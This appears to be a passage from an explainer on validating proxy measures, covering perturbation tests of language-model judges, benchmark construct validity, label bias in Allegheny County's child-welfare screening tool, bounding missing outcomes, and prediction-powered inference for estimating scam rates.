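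A surprising correlation may also have more than one explanation. In one study, EVAAS, a widely used value-added system, consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more pupils who were non-white, poor, in special education or learning English. Better teachers may avoid those schools, or the scores may reflect social inequality. Jacobs and Wallach think the second explanation is far more likely, but the correlation alone doesn't show which is right.

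Testing a proxy's *predictive validity* requires an outcome that the target should affect and that was not used to build the proxy. The usual accuracy test in machine learning instead checks how well a model predicts its own label on new data. The health-cost algorithm passed that test, yet its scores did not predict health equally well for Black and White patients. Exceptions to a prediction can also show what a proxy omits. People with low incomes generally have worse health, but students from wealthy families often have low incomes and good health. Investigating this exception would show that income leaves out family wealth.

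The last test is to check the proxy's consequences before relying on it. Its users can apply it to past cases, list the decisions that would have followed, and ask who would have gained or lost. Jacobs and Wallach, following the psychologist Samuel Messick, count these effects as part of validity. That is debatable, because a measure can be accurate and still do harm. For example, a correct measurement of a wheelchair user's standing height would lead a designer to put the kitchen counter out of reach, because standing height is the wrong proxy for the height at which that person can work. Consequences are worth checking either way, since an unexpected harm may be the first sign of a measurement fault. Under Universal Credit, for example, people with irregular paydays lost benefits because the system had measured their incomes incorrectly.

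### Changing something irrelevant

Correlations depend on what happens to vary in the records. With some proxies, testers can change the suspected contaminant themselves, as Wu and Xiao did with their simulated patients. If they leave T alone and change only C, the model above reduces to:

change in P = b × (change in C) + noise

This is a *perturbation test*. It estimates b without measuring the target, provided that the change doesn't affect the target. With the contaminated proxy, raising C by one standard deviation raises P by 0.6 on average. With 50 pairs of measurements, the standard error would be about 0.11, so the test would almost certainly detect the effect.

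The test suits language models used as judges because a tester can freely rewrite an answer. Developers often have one model grade another's answers, since human graders are slow and expensive. The judge's grade is a proxy for the quality of the answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to such judges.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. In some pairs, the two answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one version minus the share for the other, so it runs from −1 to 1, and a fair judge scores about 0.

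| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown. Three also favoured the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. A lab that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between two of its own models might therefore pick the one that writes more bullet points.

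Headings and lists may help readers, in which case formatting is part of quality and the judges are right to reward it. To check, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while the four judges preferred it in 73 to 97 per cent of the same pairs. GPT-4o preferred it 53 per cent of the time, close to the human figure. With only 30 pairs, the smallest gap between the people and the four judges (17 points) could be due to chance, but the largest (40 points) is unlikely to be.

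Testers have found other ways to make sure that a change doesn't improve the answer. *BabelJudge* (2026) lengthens an answer by repeating its sentences, which makes the answer worse, so a judge that scores the longer version higher must be rewarding length. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses seven kinds of change, four of which alter only what surrounds the answer. The other three rewrite the answer, but human evaluators saw no measurable difference in quality.

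Whether a change is irrelevant depends on the target. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) adds spelling and punctuation errors to answers and asks judges which of two options each answer supports. Bad spelling does not change which side an answer takes, so a judge's verdict should stay the same, though it should change if the target were good writing. The experimenters assume that their edits preserve the meaning, but they do not check every case.

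A judge that gave every answer the same mark would pass all these tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore also reverses the meaning of an answer, which should flip the verdict. The reversal tests whether a in the model is large enough, while changes of format or wording test whether b is close to zero. Soumik included a similar control of 25 pairs in which one answer was cut short. The judges chose the complete answer in 88 to 100 per cent of them, so they respond to quality as well as formatting.

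The five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may have different biases. Earlier studies found that judges favoured an answer because of its place in the pair, but Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04. A team that relies on a judge should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

Better instructions can help. Soumik asked the judges to mark each answer against five criteria and reason step by step, then ran every comparison again with the answers swapped and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. On 400 comparisons with known human preferences, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points to 69.5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71 per cent. The tester still has to run the formatting pairs again to find out whether the preference for markdown went away, because these figures, like the correlation of 0.6, don't measure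 that.

Many contaminants can't be changed in a test. For example, a tester can't change a stroke patient's history of seeing doctors to see whether the billing code changes. For such records, testers have to rely mostly on the list of events and the correlations.

### How well do AI benchmarks meet these standards?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the creators of language-model benchmarks had established construct validity. The researchers searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They used keywords to narrow these to 2,189 and a language model to screen out most of those. Then 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 benchmarks.

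Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78 per cent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

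The choice of tasks was often weak as well. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6 per cent reused data from earlier benchmarks. At least 27 per cent relied to some extent on convenience sampling, taking questions from whatever data were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that pupils sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model calculates with larger numbers.

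About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1 per cent) required answers in a particular format, and producing that format can itself be hard for a model. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket may get no credit, so the score partly measures formatting skill. Bean and colleagues suggest testing that skill separately and letting models try again when only the format is wrong.

These percentages are approximate. Most of the papers had only one expert reviewer, and for the 46 papers that two experts reviewed, agreement after correcting for chance was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. Disagreement between reviewers matters most for questions of judgement, such as whether a definition is contested, and less for whether a paper reports a statistical test. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and any that appeared after 2024.

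Bean and colleagues also examine one benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. It consists of grade-school math word problems, and its stated purpose is to probe informal reasoning. To answer a question, a model has to read it correctly, work out the steps and do the arithmetic. GSM8K's creators saw that arithmetic could distort the results, so they gave their own model a calculator. But the calculator is not part of the benchmark, so scores from different laboratories may not be comparable.

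Memorization is another contaminant, and the one AI researchers usually mean by "contamination". Models do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. Writing new questions is itself a perturbation test, because it removes the chance to recall answers while keeping the skill the same. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but they would want its creators to explain how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general before anyone treats a high score as evidence of that.

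## How can you find what a proxy omits when the target cannot be measured?

An omission is harder to find than a contaminant because the data has no column for the missing part of the target. You therefore have to start from the target, by splitting it into parts, marking the parts the proxy measures, and then looking for groups of people, time periods and side effects that the proxy misses.

Child-welfare screening illustrates these steps. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that state law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. For the other reports, which mostly allege neglect, call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening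 Tool has given screeners a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records on the people named in the report.

The target (T) is whether the child faces serious harm that the county could prevent. Nobody can observe that directly, so the score reflects the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates (P). Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, who describe developing the tool in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018), chose removal because it is directly observable and, in their view, a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Screeners also don't decide on removals, so they can't easily make the predictions come true.

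The first version had a second score that estimated the chance that someone would report the family again if the county did not investigate. It never came into wide use. People make repeat reports for many reasons, and a county review found the score a poor guide to which reports deserved an investigation.

### Splitting the target into parts

Both domain experts and people affected by the decision should help split the target into parts, because they know about different harms. A screener will distinguish a toddler left alone tonight from a teenager who has missed a year of school. A parent who has been investigated may mention the strain on the family, and someone who grew up in foster care may mention what can happen to a child after removal. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes a series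 of questions for such discussions, about both whether and how to build a tool.

For each part, the group asks whether the proxy would change if that part of the target got worse. For Allegheny, the answers might look like this:

| Part of the target | Would removal within two years register it? |
|---|---|
| Severe neglect that an investigator confirms | Usually, because a court may order removal |
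| Neglect that stops once the family gets help | No, because the child stays at home |
| Harm that the investigator fails to notice | No |
| Harm that begins in the third year | No |
| Harm to the child in foster care | No, because the record shows only the removal |
| Strain on a family investigated without good cause | No |

Only in the first row is the answer close to yes. Removal may still be a reasonable guide to which reports are most serious, but it would be a poor way to judge the county's family services, because this label does not distinguish a family that recovered with help from one that never needed any.

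The score misses some things that its label would record. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that it can miss an acute incident that the caller describes, because the allegation itself is not an input. Screeners hear the call and can compensate, which is one reason the developers never meant the score to replace them.

### Missing groups, missing time and side effects

You can find missing groups by counting the people who drop out at each stage of the record. The county had 76,964 referral records from April 2010 to July 2014, one for each child in each report. It investigated 46,503 of them. For the other 30,461, about 40 per cent, nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to removal. The records also leave out children whom nobody reported.

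Data can contain less information about some people than others. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites Virginia Eubanks, who has written a book about automated social services, on families who pay for their own care. The county has a record of a poorer parent's visits to a public clinic but not of another parent's visits to a private therapist, so two families with the same troubles can get different scores.

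Both the label and the training data leave out later events. The label covers only removals within two years, although a baby in a report has nearly 18 years of childhood left. The county can check how much this matters by following its oldest cases for longer. If 100 children in a cohort are removed within two years and another 40 in the next three, the label misses 40 of the 140 removals over five years, or 29 per cent. The training data ends in July 2014. At the end of that year, Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, and reports increased, so the tool was used on a mix of reports that its training data did not contain.

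Side effects are changes caused by people acting on the proxy. Eubanks found that families the tool marks as high-risk may withdraw from community networks, which leaves parents more isolated and stressed. That could make a child less safe, but the model has no variable that records the cause.

Wang and colleagues use an invented example to show that a little thought can uncover many side effects. A state replaces its minimum driving age with a model that predicts each applicant's risk of an accident. Parents can no longer plan when to buy a car. Families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, which pushes up house prices there. Teenagers who pass believe they are safe drivers and take more risks, and classmates bully those who fail. The model's developers could have predicted these effects, but not from the accident data.

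### Five sources of bias in a label

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) identify five sources of bias that can make a label differ systematically from the outcome decision-makers care about.

*Outcome measurement error* is the gap between the recorded outcome and the target, as when courts use arrests to measure crime or employers use managers' reviews to measure job performance. In child welfare, whether a child is removed from home depends partly on the investigator. According to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, a worker's opinion of the risk may in some cases account for most of the variation in removals.

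*Intervention effects* arise when past decisions changed the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care. Similarly, a family that kept its child because the county helped appears in the data as a low-risk case. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on such data underestimate the risk for the people who would respond best to help.

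*Selective labels* are outcomes that can be observed only if an earlier decision went a certain way. For example, a court can observe whether a defendant commits a new offence while awaiting trial only if a judge released them.

*Selection bias* arises when the people who made those earlier decisions did not choose at random. Models that predict re-arrest work less well for groups that judges used to deny bail, because the data include few people from those groups.

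*Confounding* means that something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, a screener who hears that a parent is drunk right now is more likely to send an investigator, and the drinking also makes the child's removal more likely.

Selective labels, selection bias and confounding are easy to mix up. Suppose the screeners tossed a coin for every report. Half the outcomes would be missing, but the other half would be a random sample, so the labels would be selective without selection bias. If the screeners instead relied on the number of earlier reports on file, analysts could correct for the bias by comparing families with the same number. If the screeners relied on what they heard on the phone, analysts could not fully correct for the bias, because the call is not in the data.

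Measurement error can affect any label. The other four matter only when the decision can change the outcome or determine whether anyone sees it. They don't arise when a model estimates the calories in a meal, because a guess doesn't change the calories. Much of the research on how people work with AI models uses tasks like this. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments and found that 66 treated the proxy as the target, gave people and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes.

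### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

The developers trained and tested Allegheny's model only on reports that the county had investigated, but screeners see its score before they decide whether to investigate. The developers later found that their first accuracy figures were too high, partly because siblings from the same report could appear in both the training and the test data. After they fixed that, their best new model reached a c-statistic of 0.80. This figure still describes only investigated reports, and splitting the data differently can't extend it to reports that the county didn't investigate.

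The resulting error can make the model overstate or understate risk. Suppose 1,000 reports concern families with similar, mostly clean records, and screeners investigate only the 100 in which the caller says something alarming. Ten of those lead to removal, so the model estimates the risk for such families at 10 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the other 900 would have led to removal, the true rate is (10 + 9)/1,000 = 1.9 per cent, and the model's estimate is about five times too high.

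A bail model trained only on released defendants may understate the risk of reoffending. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants with similar records and releases the 300 whose families come to court to support them. Of those 300, 10 per cent reoffend, but 30 per cent of the other 700 would have if released. The model learns a risk of 10 per cent, although the true rate for all 1,000 is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 per cent. A court that relied on the model would release people who look safe only because the judge jailed others with similar records.

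### How far off could the missing outcomes be?

Even when an outcome is missing, it has to lie between 0 and 100 per cent, which puts a bound on the total. Suppose a tool intervenes in 30 per cent of cases, and 8 per cent of the other 70 per cent have a bad outcome. An analyst wants to know how many cases would have gone badly without any intervention. Let q be the unknown percentage of the 30 per cent that would have done so:

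overall rate = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × q = 5.6 + 0.3q

The overall rate is between 5.6 per cent, if none of the missing cases would have gone badly, and 35.6 per cent, if all of them would have. The range is 30 points wide because 30 per cent of the outcomes are missing, and it stays that wide however many more cases the analyst collects. To narrow it, the analyst has to assume something about the missing cases.

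| Assumption about the 30 per cent | Overall rate without intervention |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% to 35.6% |
| At least as risky as the others | 8% to 35.6% |
| At least as risky, and at most half would go badly | 8% to 20.6% |
| At least as risky, and at most three times as risky | 8% to 12.8% |
| Exactly as risky as the others | 8% |

An expert can dispute each of these assumptions. Someone who simply reports the 8 per cent seen among the other cases is making the last assumption. It is the strongest in the table, and the least plausible if the tool is any good at finding risky cases.

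The same arithmetic applies to Allegheny. Before the county introduced the tool, screeners turned down 52 per cent of reports, and 13 per cent of the children they referred for investigation were removed within two years. If each report concerned one child, investigating every report would have led to the removal of between 6.2 per cent (0.48 × 13) and 58.2 per cent (6.2 + 52) of the children. If the rejected reports were on average no riskier than the ones referred, the upper limit falls to 13 per cent.

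That assumption seems reasonable, since screeners try to pick the worrying reports, but they sometimes make serious mistakes. The county reviewed cases that had ended in critical incidents and found many in which screeners had rejected several earlier calls, though each decision was defensible on its own. These cases show that screeners missed individual children, but not that the average child in a rejected report was at higher risk.

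Differences between screeners can narrow the range further. Cheng and Chouldechova found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that senior workers at a child-abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation, even at the same score. Suppose calls reach screeners at random. A junior screener investigates 40 of every 100 calls, and 6 lead to removal. A senior screener investigates 60, and 7 lead to removal. If the senior screener would have picked all the calls the junior one did, the 20 extra investigations produced one extra removal, a rate of 5 per cent.

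If the 40 calls that even the senior screener turns down are no riskier than those 20, they account for at most two removals. The overall rate then lies between 7 and 9 per cent, instead of between 7 and 47. The comparison requires that calls reach screeners at random, so it is invalid if supervisors give senior staff the harder ones.

### Comparing proxies that have different faults

An agency often has several imperfect measures of the same target. Guerdan and colleagues list some for child welfare: repeat reports, removal of the child, hospital admissions, whether an investigator substantiates the allegation, and whether the family is accepted for services. They suggest training a model on one of these and checking how well it predicts the others, which is a test of convergent validity.

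Cases where the measures disagree are more useful for finding omissions. Suppose 40 of the children in a year's reports later go to hospital with injuries. Of these, 30 had high scores and 10 had low ones. Staff can read the ten low-scoring children's files in a day or two. If seven of the ten families had recently moved to the county, the team has found a group that the score misses because new arrivals have no local records. An average over thousands of children would probably have hidden those seven.

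This works only if the measures have different faults. Investigators' findings, services and removals all miss families that nobody has reported. Hospital admissions do not depend on a report, but they miss neglect that causes no injury. A child who suffers at home without being injured or noticed will be missing from all five measures.

### Imagining a case that scores well and is plainly bad

Chouldechova and colleagues propose an "oracle test", in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry you. Greater accuracy can't fix the concerns that remain, so most of them will be about the choice of proxy or how people use the prediction.

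It helps to imagine a specific case. One might be a child with the lowest possible score who is nevertheless in danger, such as a child of violent but well-off parents whom no agency has ever dealt with. Another might be a child whose family leaves the county a month after the report, so the county's files may never include a later removal. It is also useful to imagine a child with a high score. Wang and colleagues point out that the model doesn't distinguish high scores caused by poverty from those caused by abuse. Even a perfect prediction of removal would not separate the two, although money might solve the poverty but not the abuse.

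In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies a similar test to COMPAS. He asks whether its use would be just if journalists had found no racial disparity in its errors. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime that has not happened. That objection concerns what a court owes a defendant, which no measure of arrests captures.

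The method depends on who takes part, and imagining a case doesn't show how often such cases occur. Children in violent, well-off families may be one in ten of the children at risk or one in a thousand. Someone has to look for evidence of how common they are before changing the tool because of them.

### Varying the gap until the decision flips

When nobody knows how large a gap is, an analyst can use a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose county records show serious harm to 12 in 1,000 children in district A and 8 in 1,000 in district B, so the county plans to send its extra staff to A. But more families in B use private services, so the records may miss some of the harm there. If the records include a share s of the harm in B, the true rate there is 8/s per 1,000. That exceeds 12 when s is below two thirds, so the decision would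 change if the records miss more than a third of the harm in B.

The county now only has to judge whether the records could plausibly miss a third of the harm, not find out exactly how much they miss. If doctors and teachers in B think a tenth is more likely, the county can keep its plan. If they think a half is possible, it should investigate further before it moves anyone.

Guerdan and colleagues describe a similar method for risk scores, which tests how much error in the outcome data would invalidate a fairness comparison. They also want methods that vary several biases at once, because biases can combine. For example, if a tenth of the recorded cases in A are false alarms, the true rate there is 10.8, and the decision reverses when the records miss only 26 per cent of the harm in B.

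A sensitivity analysis covers only the gaps that someone has included. The other methods have the same weakness in different forms, and none can find an omission that nobody has thought to look for and that leaves no trace in the data. In the county's case, some children came to serious harm after calls about them had been repeatedly rejected. The harm left a record, which led people to look back and find the rejected calls. If a harmed child is never reported, never goes to hospital and never tells anyone, no analysis of the county's files will reveal the harm.

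### Are some gaps beyond repair?

Wang and colleagues argue that the gap between proxy and target can't be closed for one large class of tools. They call this class *predictive optimisation*, which means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. It includes Allegheny's tool, COMPAS, and Optum's ImpactPro, which used health cost as its label.

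They argue that developers can rarely observe the outcome they care about, so they have to predict a proxy, and a better model only predicts the proxy better. Social scientists have the same difficulty, but they mostly use proxies to study groups, whereas these tools use them to make decisions about individuals. Running experiments or collecting local data can fix some problems, but both take time and money, so a tool that needs years of local trials can't be as quick and cheap as the vendor promised.

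Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume such a tool illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids this problem and six others, including changes in the population and people gaming the system. Critics now usually have to prove harm after a tool is in use. The presumption is weaker where little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday, and stronger where a court or government agency imposes a burden that the person can't avoid. They also suggest alternatives, such as the system American states used to give out the first COVID-19 vaccines, which relied on simple categories such as age and occupation that people could understand and argue about.

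To support the claim, they examined eight consequential tools for each of the seven problems. They found some evidence of every problem in every tool, but rated it as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations. They have concrete evidence of the gap between proxy and target for only three tools: COMPAS, Allegheny's and Optum's. They attribute the weaker ratings to secretive vendors and a lack of research. That may be right, but the table still can't show how serious the gap is for the other five tools.

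One reply is that some decisions need only a prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues answer in an appendix, give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The decision depends on the chance of rain and doesn't affect it. Their main case is hip and knee replacement, where a patient who dies within a year goes through a painful recovery for little benefit. They propose giving the operations of the 10 per cent of patients at highest risk of death to healthier patients. By their figures, this would avert 10,512 futile operations and postpone 38,533 for people who would have survived the year.

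Wang and colleagues object that survival doesn't measure how much pain an operation relieves, whether it causes complications, or how much risk a patient would accept for the chance to walk again. They also object that nearly four patients would wait for every futile operation avoided, but this objection is weaker because other patients would have operations in their place.

Another reply is that the alternatives have gaps too. Without a model, agencies use rules or personal judgement, and Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a tool with whichever of these it would replace. They cite research on housing vouchers, where the priority categories loosely combined ideas about who deserves help, who has local ties and who is ill. Nobody had tied these categories to a specific housing outcome, so they were also proxies, though unintended ones.

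In Allegheny, the alternative to the tool was the screener's own judgement. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the tool was introduced, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send an investigator if a report concerned a Black child rather than a White one, and 6 points more likely when the children had the same risk score. After it was introduced, the 11-point gap shrank by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Screeners also made fewer errors of both kinds for both groups.

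The finding about errors is weaker than the others. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a decision as wrong based on whether the child was later removed, so they judge the tool by the same proxy it predicts. Two of the three researchers also helped develop the tool. The narrower gaps are harder to dismiss because they come from counts of what the county did, but a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean that the county investigated the right children.

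The strongest reply comes from a randomised trial in another child-protection agency, which Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise. The economists Grimon and Mills gave some workers, but not others, access to a risk score. Access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. An injury is much closer to the target than a removal is, and it does not depend on a caseworker's decision. The results suggested that the score left screeners free to concentrate on other aspects of the allegation. If so, the proxy still had its gap, but screeners compensated for it. The trial is limited because injuries omit most neglect and only 4 per cent of the children in that system were Black.

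Wang and colleagues are probably right that the gap can't be closed, but a tool with a gap can still do good. Their demand for evidence from the developer still stands, because the trial is the kind of evidence they ask for. All four later joined Liu and colleagues in arguing that a tool should be judged by its effect on people's lives. Few tools could pass such a test today. Narayanan, one of the four, writes that vendors of hiring software advertise bias audits, but that as far as he knows none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) still describe the evidence on how child protection tools affect practice as limited.

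## How is a proxy checked when the target can be measured for some cases?

A team can compare a proxy with its target directly if it has *paired data*, which are cases where both are known. For example, a platform has paired data for posts that both a classifier and a human reviewer have judged. The comparison can still mislead because the cases with a known target may be unusual. It can also mislead because a proxy that is often wrong about individual cases may be right about averages, or the reverse.

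Darmon and colleagues divide checking a proxy into four questions. Meta's proxymate software offers 46 statistical checks for answering them, and the table gives one for each question.

| Question | One check | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Do the labelled cases represent the population? | Effective sample size | An estimate that really rests on a few cases |
| Does the proxy agree with the target case by case? | Sensitivity | Positive cases that the proxy misses |
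| Does the proxy give the right total? | Gap between the two totals, as a share of the target's total | Errors that add up instead of cancelling |
| Does the relation hold in new settings? | I², the share of variation between settings that chance does not explain | A relation that changes from one setting to another |

The order matters, because if the labelled cases don't represent the population, the later checks describe the wrong population.

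At Meta, collecting proxy and target measurements for the same cases was often harder than analysing them. Teams often hadn't logged the proxy in advance, so they had to start with a new group of cases and wait until the target could be measured. The two measurements were also frequently stored in separate data systems. A team that may want to check a proxy later should start recording it early.

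### Do the labelled cases represent the population?

Reviewers rarely see a random sample. Suppose that 5 per cent of a platform's accounts carry a warning flag, and experts have reviewed 800 flagged accounts and 200 unflagged ones. They found scams in 320 of the 800 flagged accounts (40 per cent) and 2 of the 200 unflagged ones (1 per cent). The scam rate is 32.2 per cent in the reviewed sample but only about 2.95 per cent across the platform (0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 1).

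This correction is *importance weighting*. Each labelled case gets a weight w, which is the share of its kind in the population divided by the share of its kind in the sample. A flagged account has a weight of 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625 and an unflagged one has a weight of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so one unflagged account counts as much as 76 flagged ones. The *effective sample size* shows how much information is left:

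effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 1,000² / 4,516 ≈ 221

The 1,000 reviews give an estimate about as precise as 221 random ones would. Even that overstates the precision here, because about a third of the estimate comes from the two scams the experts found among the unflagged accounts. If they had found four, the estimate would have been 3.9 per cent.

Weighting, like the corrections for Allegheny's screeners, can't remove bias caused by something the records omit. For example, reviewers may have opened those 200 unflagged accounts because something looked odd about them. The weights are most trustworthy when the platform set the sampling rates itself. Otherwise, analysts must estimate those rates from the records.

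When the effective sample size is too low, Darmon and colleagues recommend labelling more of the under-represented cases, limiting the claim to groups that the sample covers well, or reporting a range of estimates under different assumptions.

### Does the proxy agree case by case?

A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that a proxy is accurate when most cases have the same answer. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers wanted a language model to grade the assistant's answers, so they tested five candidate judges on 6,853 items that physicians had marked as meeting or not meeting a criterion. The physicians marked 77 per cent as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77 per cent of the time without catching a single failure.

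The developers therefore looked at the two kinds of item separately. This gives a judge's *specificity*, the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative, as well as its sensitivity. The judge that always answers "met" has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero.

These figures need the same weights as the totals. Suppose a classifier catches 288 of the 320 scams among the flagged accounts in the example above, and neither of the two among the unflagged accounts. Its sensitivity in the reviewed sample is 288/322, or 89 per cent. After weighting, the 320 flagged scams count as 20 and the two unflagged ones as 9.5, so the classifier catches 18 of 29.5, and its sensitivity is 61 per cent.

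If a proxy is consistently too high or too low, analysts can recalibrate it. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models scored diagnoses about one point lower than expert panels did on a five-point scale. The researchers used expert scores for 300 AI diagnoses and 30 ward diagnoses to fit an *isotonic regression*, a rule that converts the jury's scores to the experts' scale without reversing their order. This removed the average gap, but the method guarantees that result, so it isn't evidence that the jury judges well. The conversion also cut the difference between the best and worst results from 29 to 13 per cent, because the raised scores clustered below the maximum of five.

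A proxy can give a correct average without adding any information. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language-model judges with workers' ratings of AI responses. After calibration, the judges predicted the share of responses that workers would find acceptable with an error of at most 0.1 percentage points. A constant fitted to the workers' ratings, without any judge, did about as well.

Recalibration can't fix a proxy that ranks cases wrongly. If a classifier gives an honest account a score of 0.8 and a scam 0.6, any conversion that preserves the order will still rate the honest account as more suspicious, so the team needs a better classifier.

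### Does the proxy give the right total?

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a proxy that covers every case with a target that experts have measured on a sample:

estimated T = P(all cases) + [T(sample) − P(sample)]

The corrected estimate is the proxy's average over all cases plus the average difference, target minus proxy, in a random sample where both were measured. For example, a classifier might flag 12 per cent of all cases. In a random sample that experts have reviewed, it flags 14 per cent and the experts flag 9 per cent. The corrected estimate is 12 + (9 − 14) = 7 per cent.

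This is lower than the experts' 9 per cent because the sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged cases than the population (14 against 12 per cent), and so probably a higher share of real cases. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces the formula to a survey-sampling method from 1976, and Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the connection.

Whether the correction is better than the experts' figure depends on how well the proxy tracks the target. Suppose that in the sample of 1,000 cases, the classifier and the experts both pick out 80, the classifier alone picks out another 60, and the experts alone pick out another 10. The classifier has also scored a million other cases, so chance hardly affects the 12 per cent.

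| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' sample alone | 9.0% | ±1.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.0% | ±1.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 0.56 | 7.9% | ±1.3 points |

The last row uses a refinement that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, in which a number λ controls how much the proxy counts:

estimated T = λ × P(all cases) + [T(sample) − λ × P(sample)]

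Setting λ = 0 gives the experts' average, and setting λ = 1 gives the original formula. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as the experts' sample alone. But a weak proxy saves little work. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, the judges explained at most 8.5 per cent of the variation in workers' ratings, so even the best λ could shrink the standard error by only about 4 per cent.

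Correcting a proxy that is already good enough makes the estimate worse. Darmon and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference (with λ = 1) reduces the average squared error only if

|bias of the proxy| > σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between target and proxy across cases, and n is the number of reviewed cases. In the example, σ is about 26 percentage points. With 1,000 reviews, the threshold is 0.8 points, and a bias of 5 points is far above it. With 100 reviews, the threshold is 2.6 points. If the proxy were really off by only 1 point, the correction would remove an error of 1 point and typically add one of 2.6.

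The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the bias in advance. A team with only those 100 reviews can't tell a bias of 1 point from no bias, so it needs another reason to leave the proxy unchanged, such as a larger comparison from an earlier year.

### Three rejected measures of scams

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the reviewed sample represents the population, or that analysts have reweighted it so that it does. Darmon and colleagues describe a case from Meta that shows what happens when neither is true.

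The company wanted to know how common scams were among more than a million accounts on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts, but these came from a queue in which flagged content was overrepresented. The team tested three proxies for the experts' verdict: a larger-scale human review (proxy A) and two language-model classifiers (proxies B and C).

Experts found scams in 31.9 per cent of the accounts they reviewed, but the reweighted estimate for the whole platform was 3.0 per cent. Although Proxy A agreed closely with the experts on the unweighted sample, its weighted sensitivity was only 17.3 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for B and 30.1 per cent for C. All three proxies did well on the flagged accounts that filled the queue and badly on the rest.

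Prediction-powered inference lowered proxy A's estimate of the scam rate only from 13.9 to 10.7 per cent, still about three and a half times the reweighted figure. The correction came from a sample of mostly suspicious accounts, so it couldn't remove proxy A's errors on ordinary ones. The team rejected all three proxies and started work on a combination of several.

The evidence supports the rejection better than it supports the exact figures. The sample failed the check on effective sample size, so the 3.0 per cent rate and the three sensitivities may depend on a few heavily weighted accounts. Darmon and colleagues call 3.0 per cent the best available estimate rather than the true rate. But the team didn't need the exact rate to see that it had no good evidence for any of the three.

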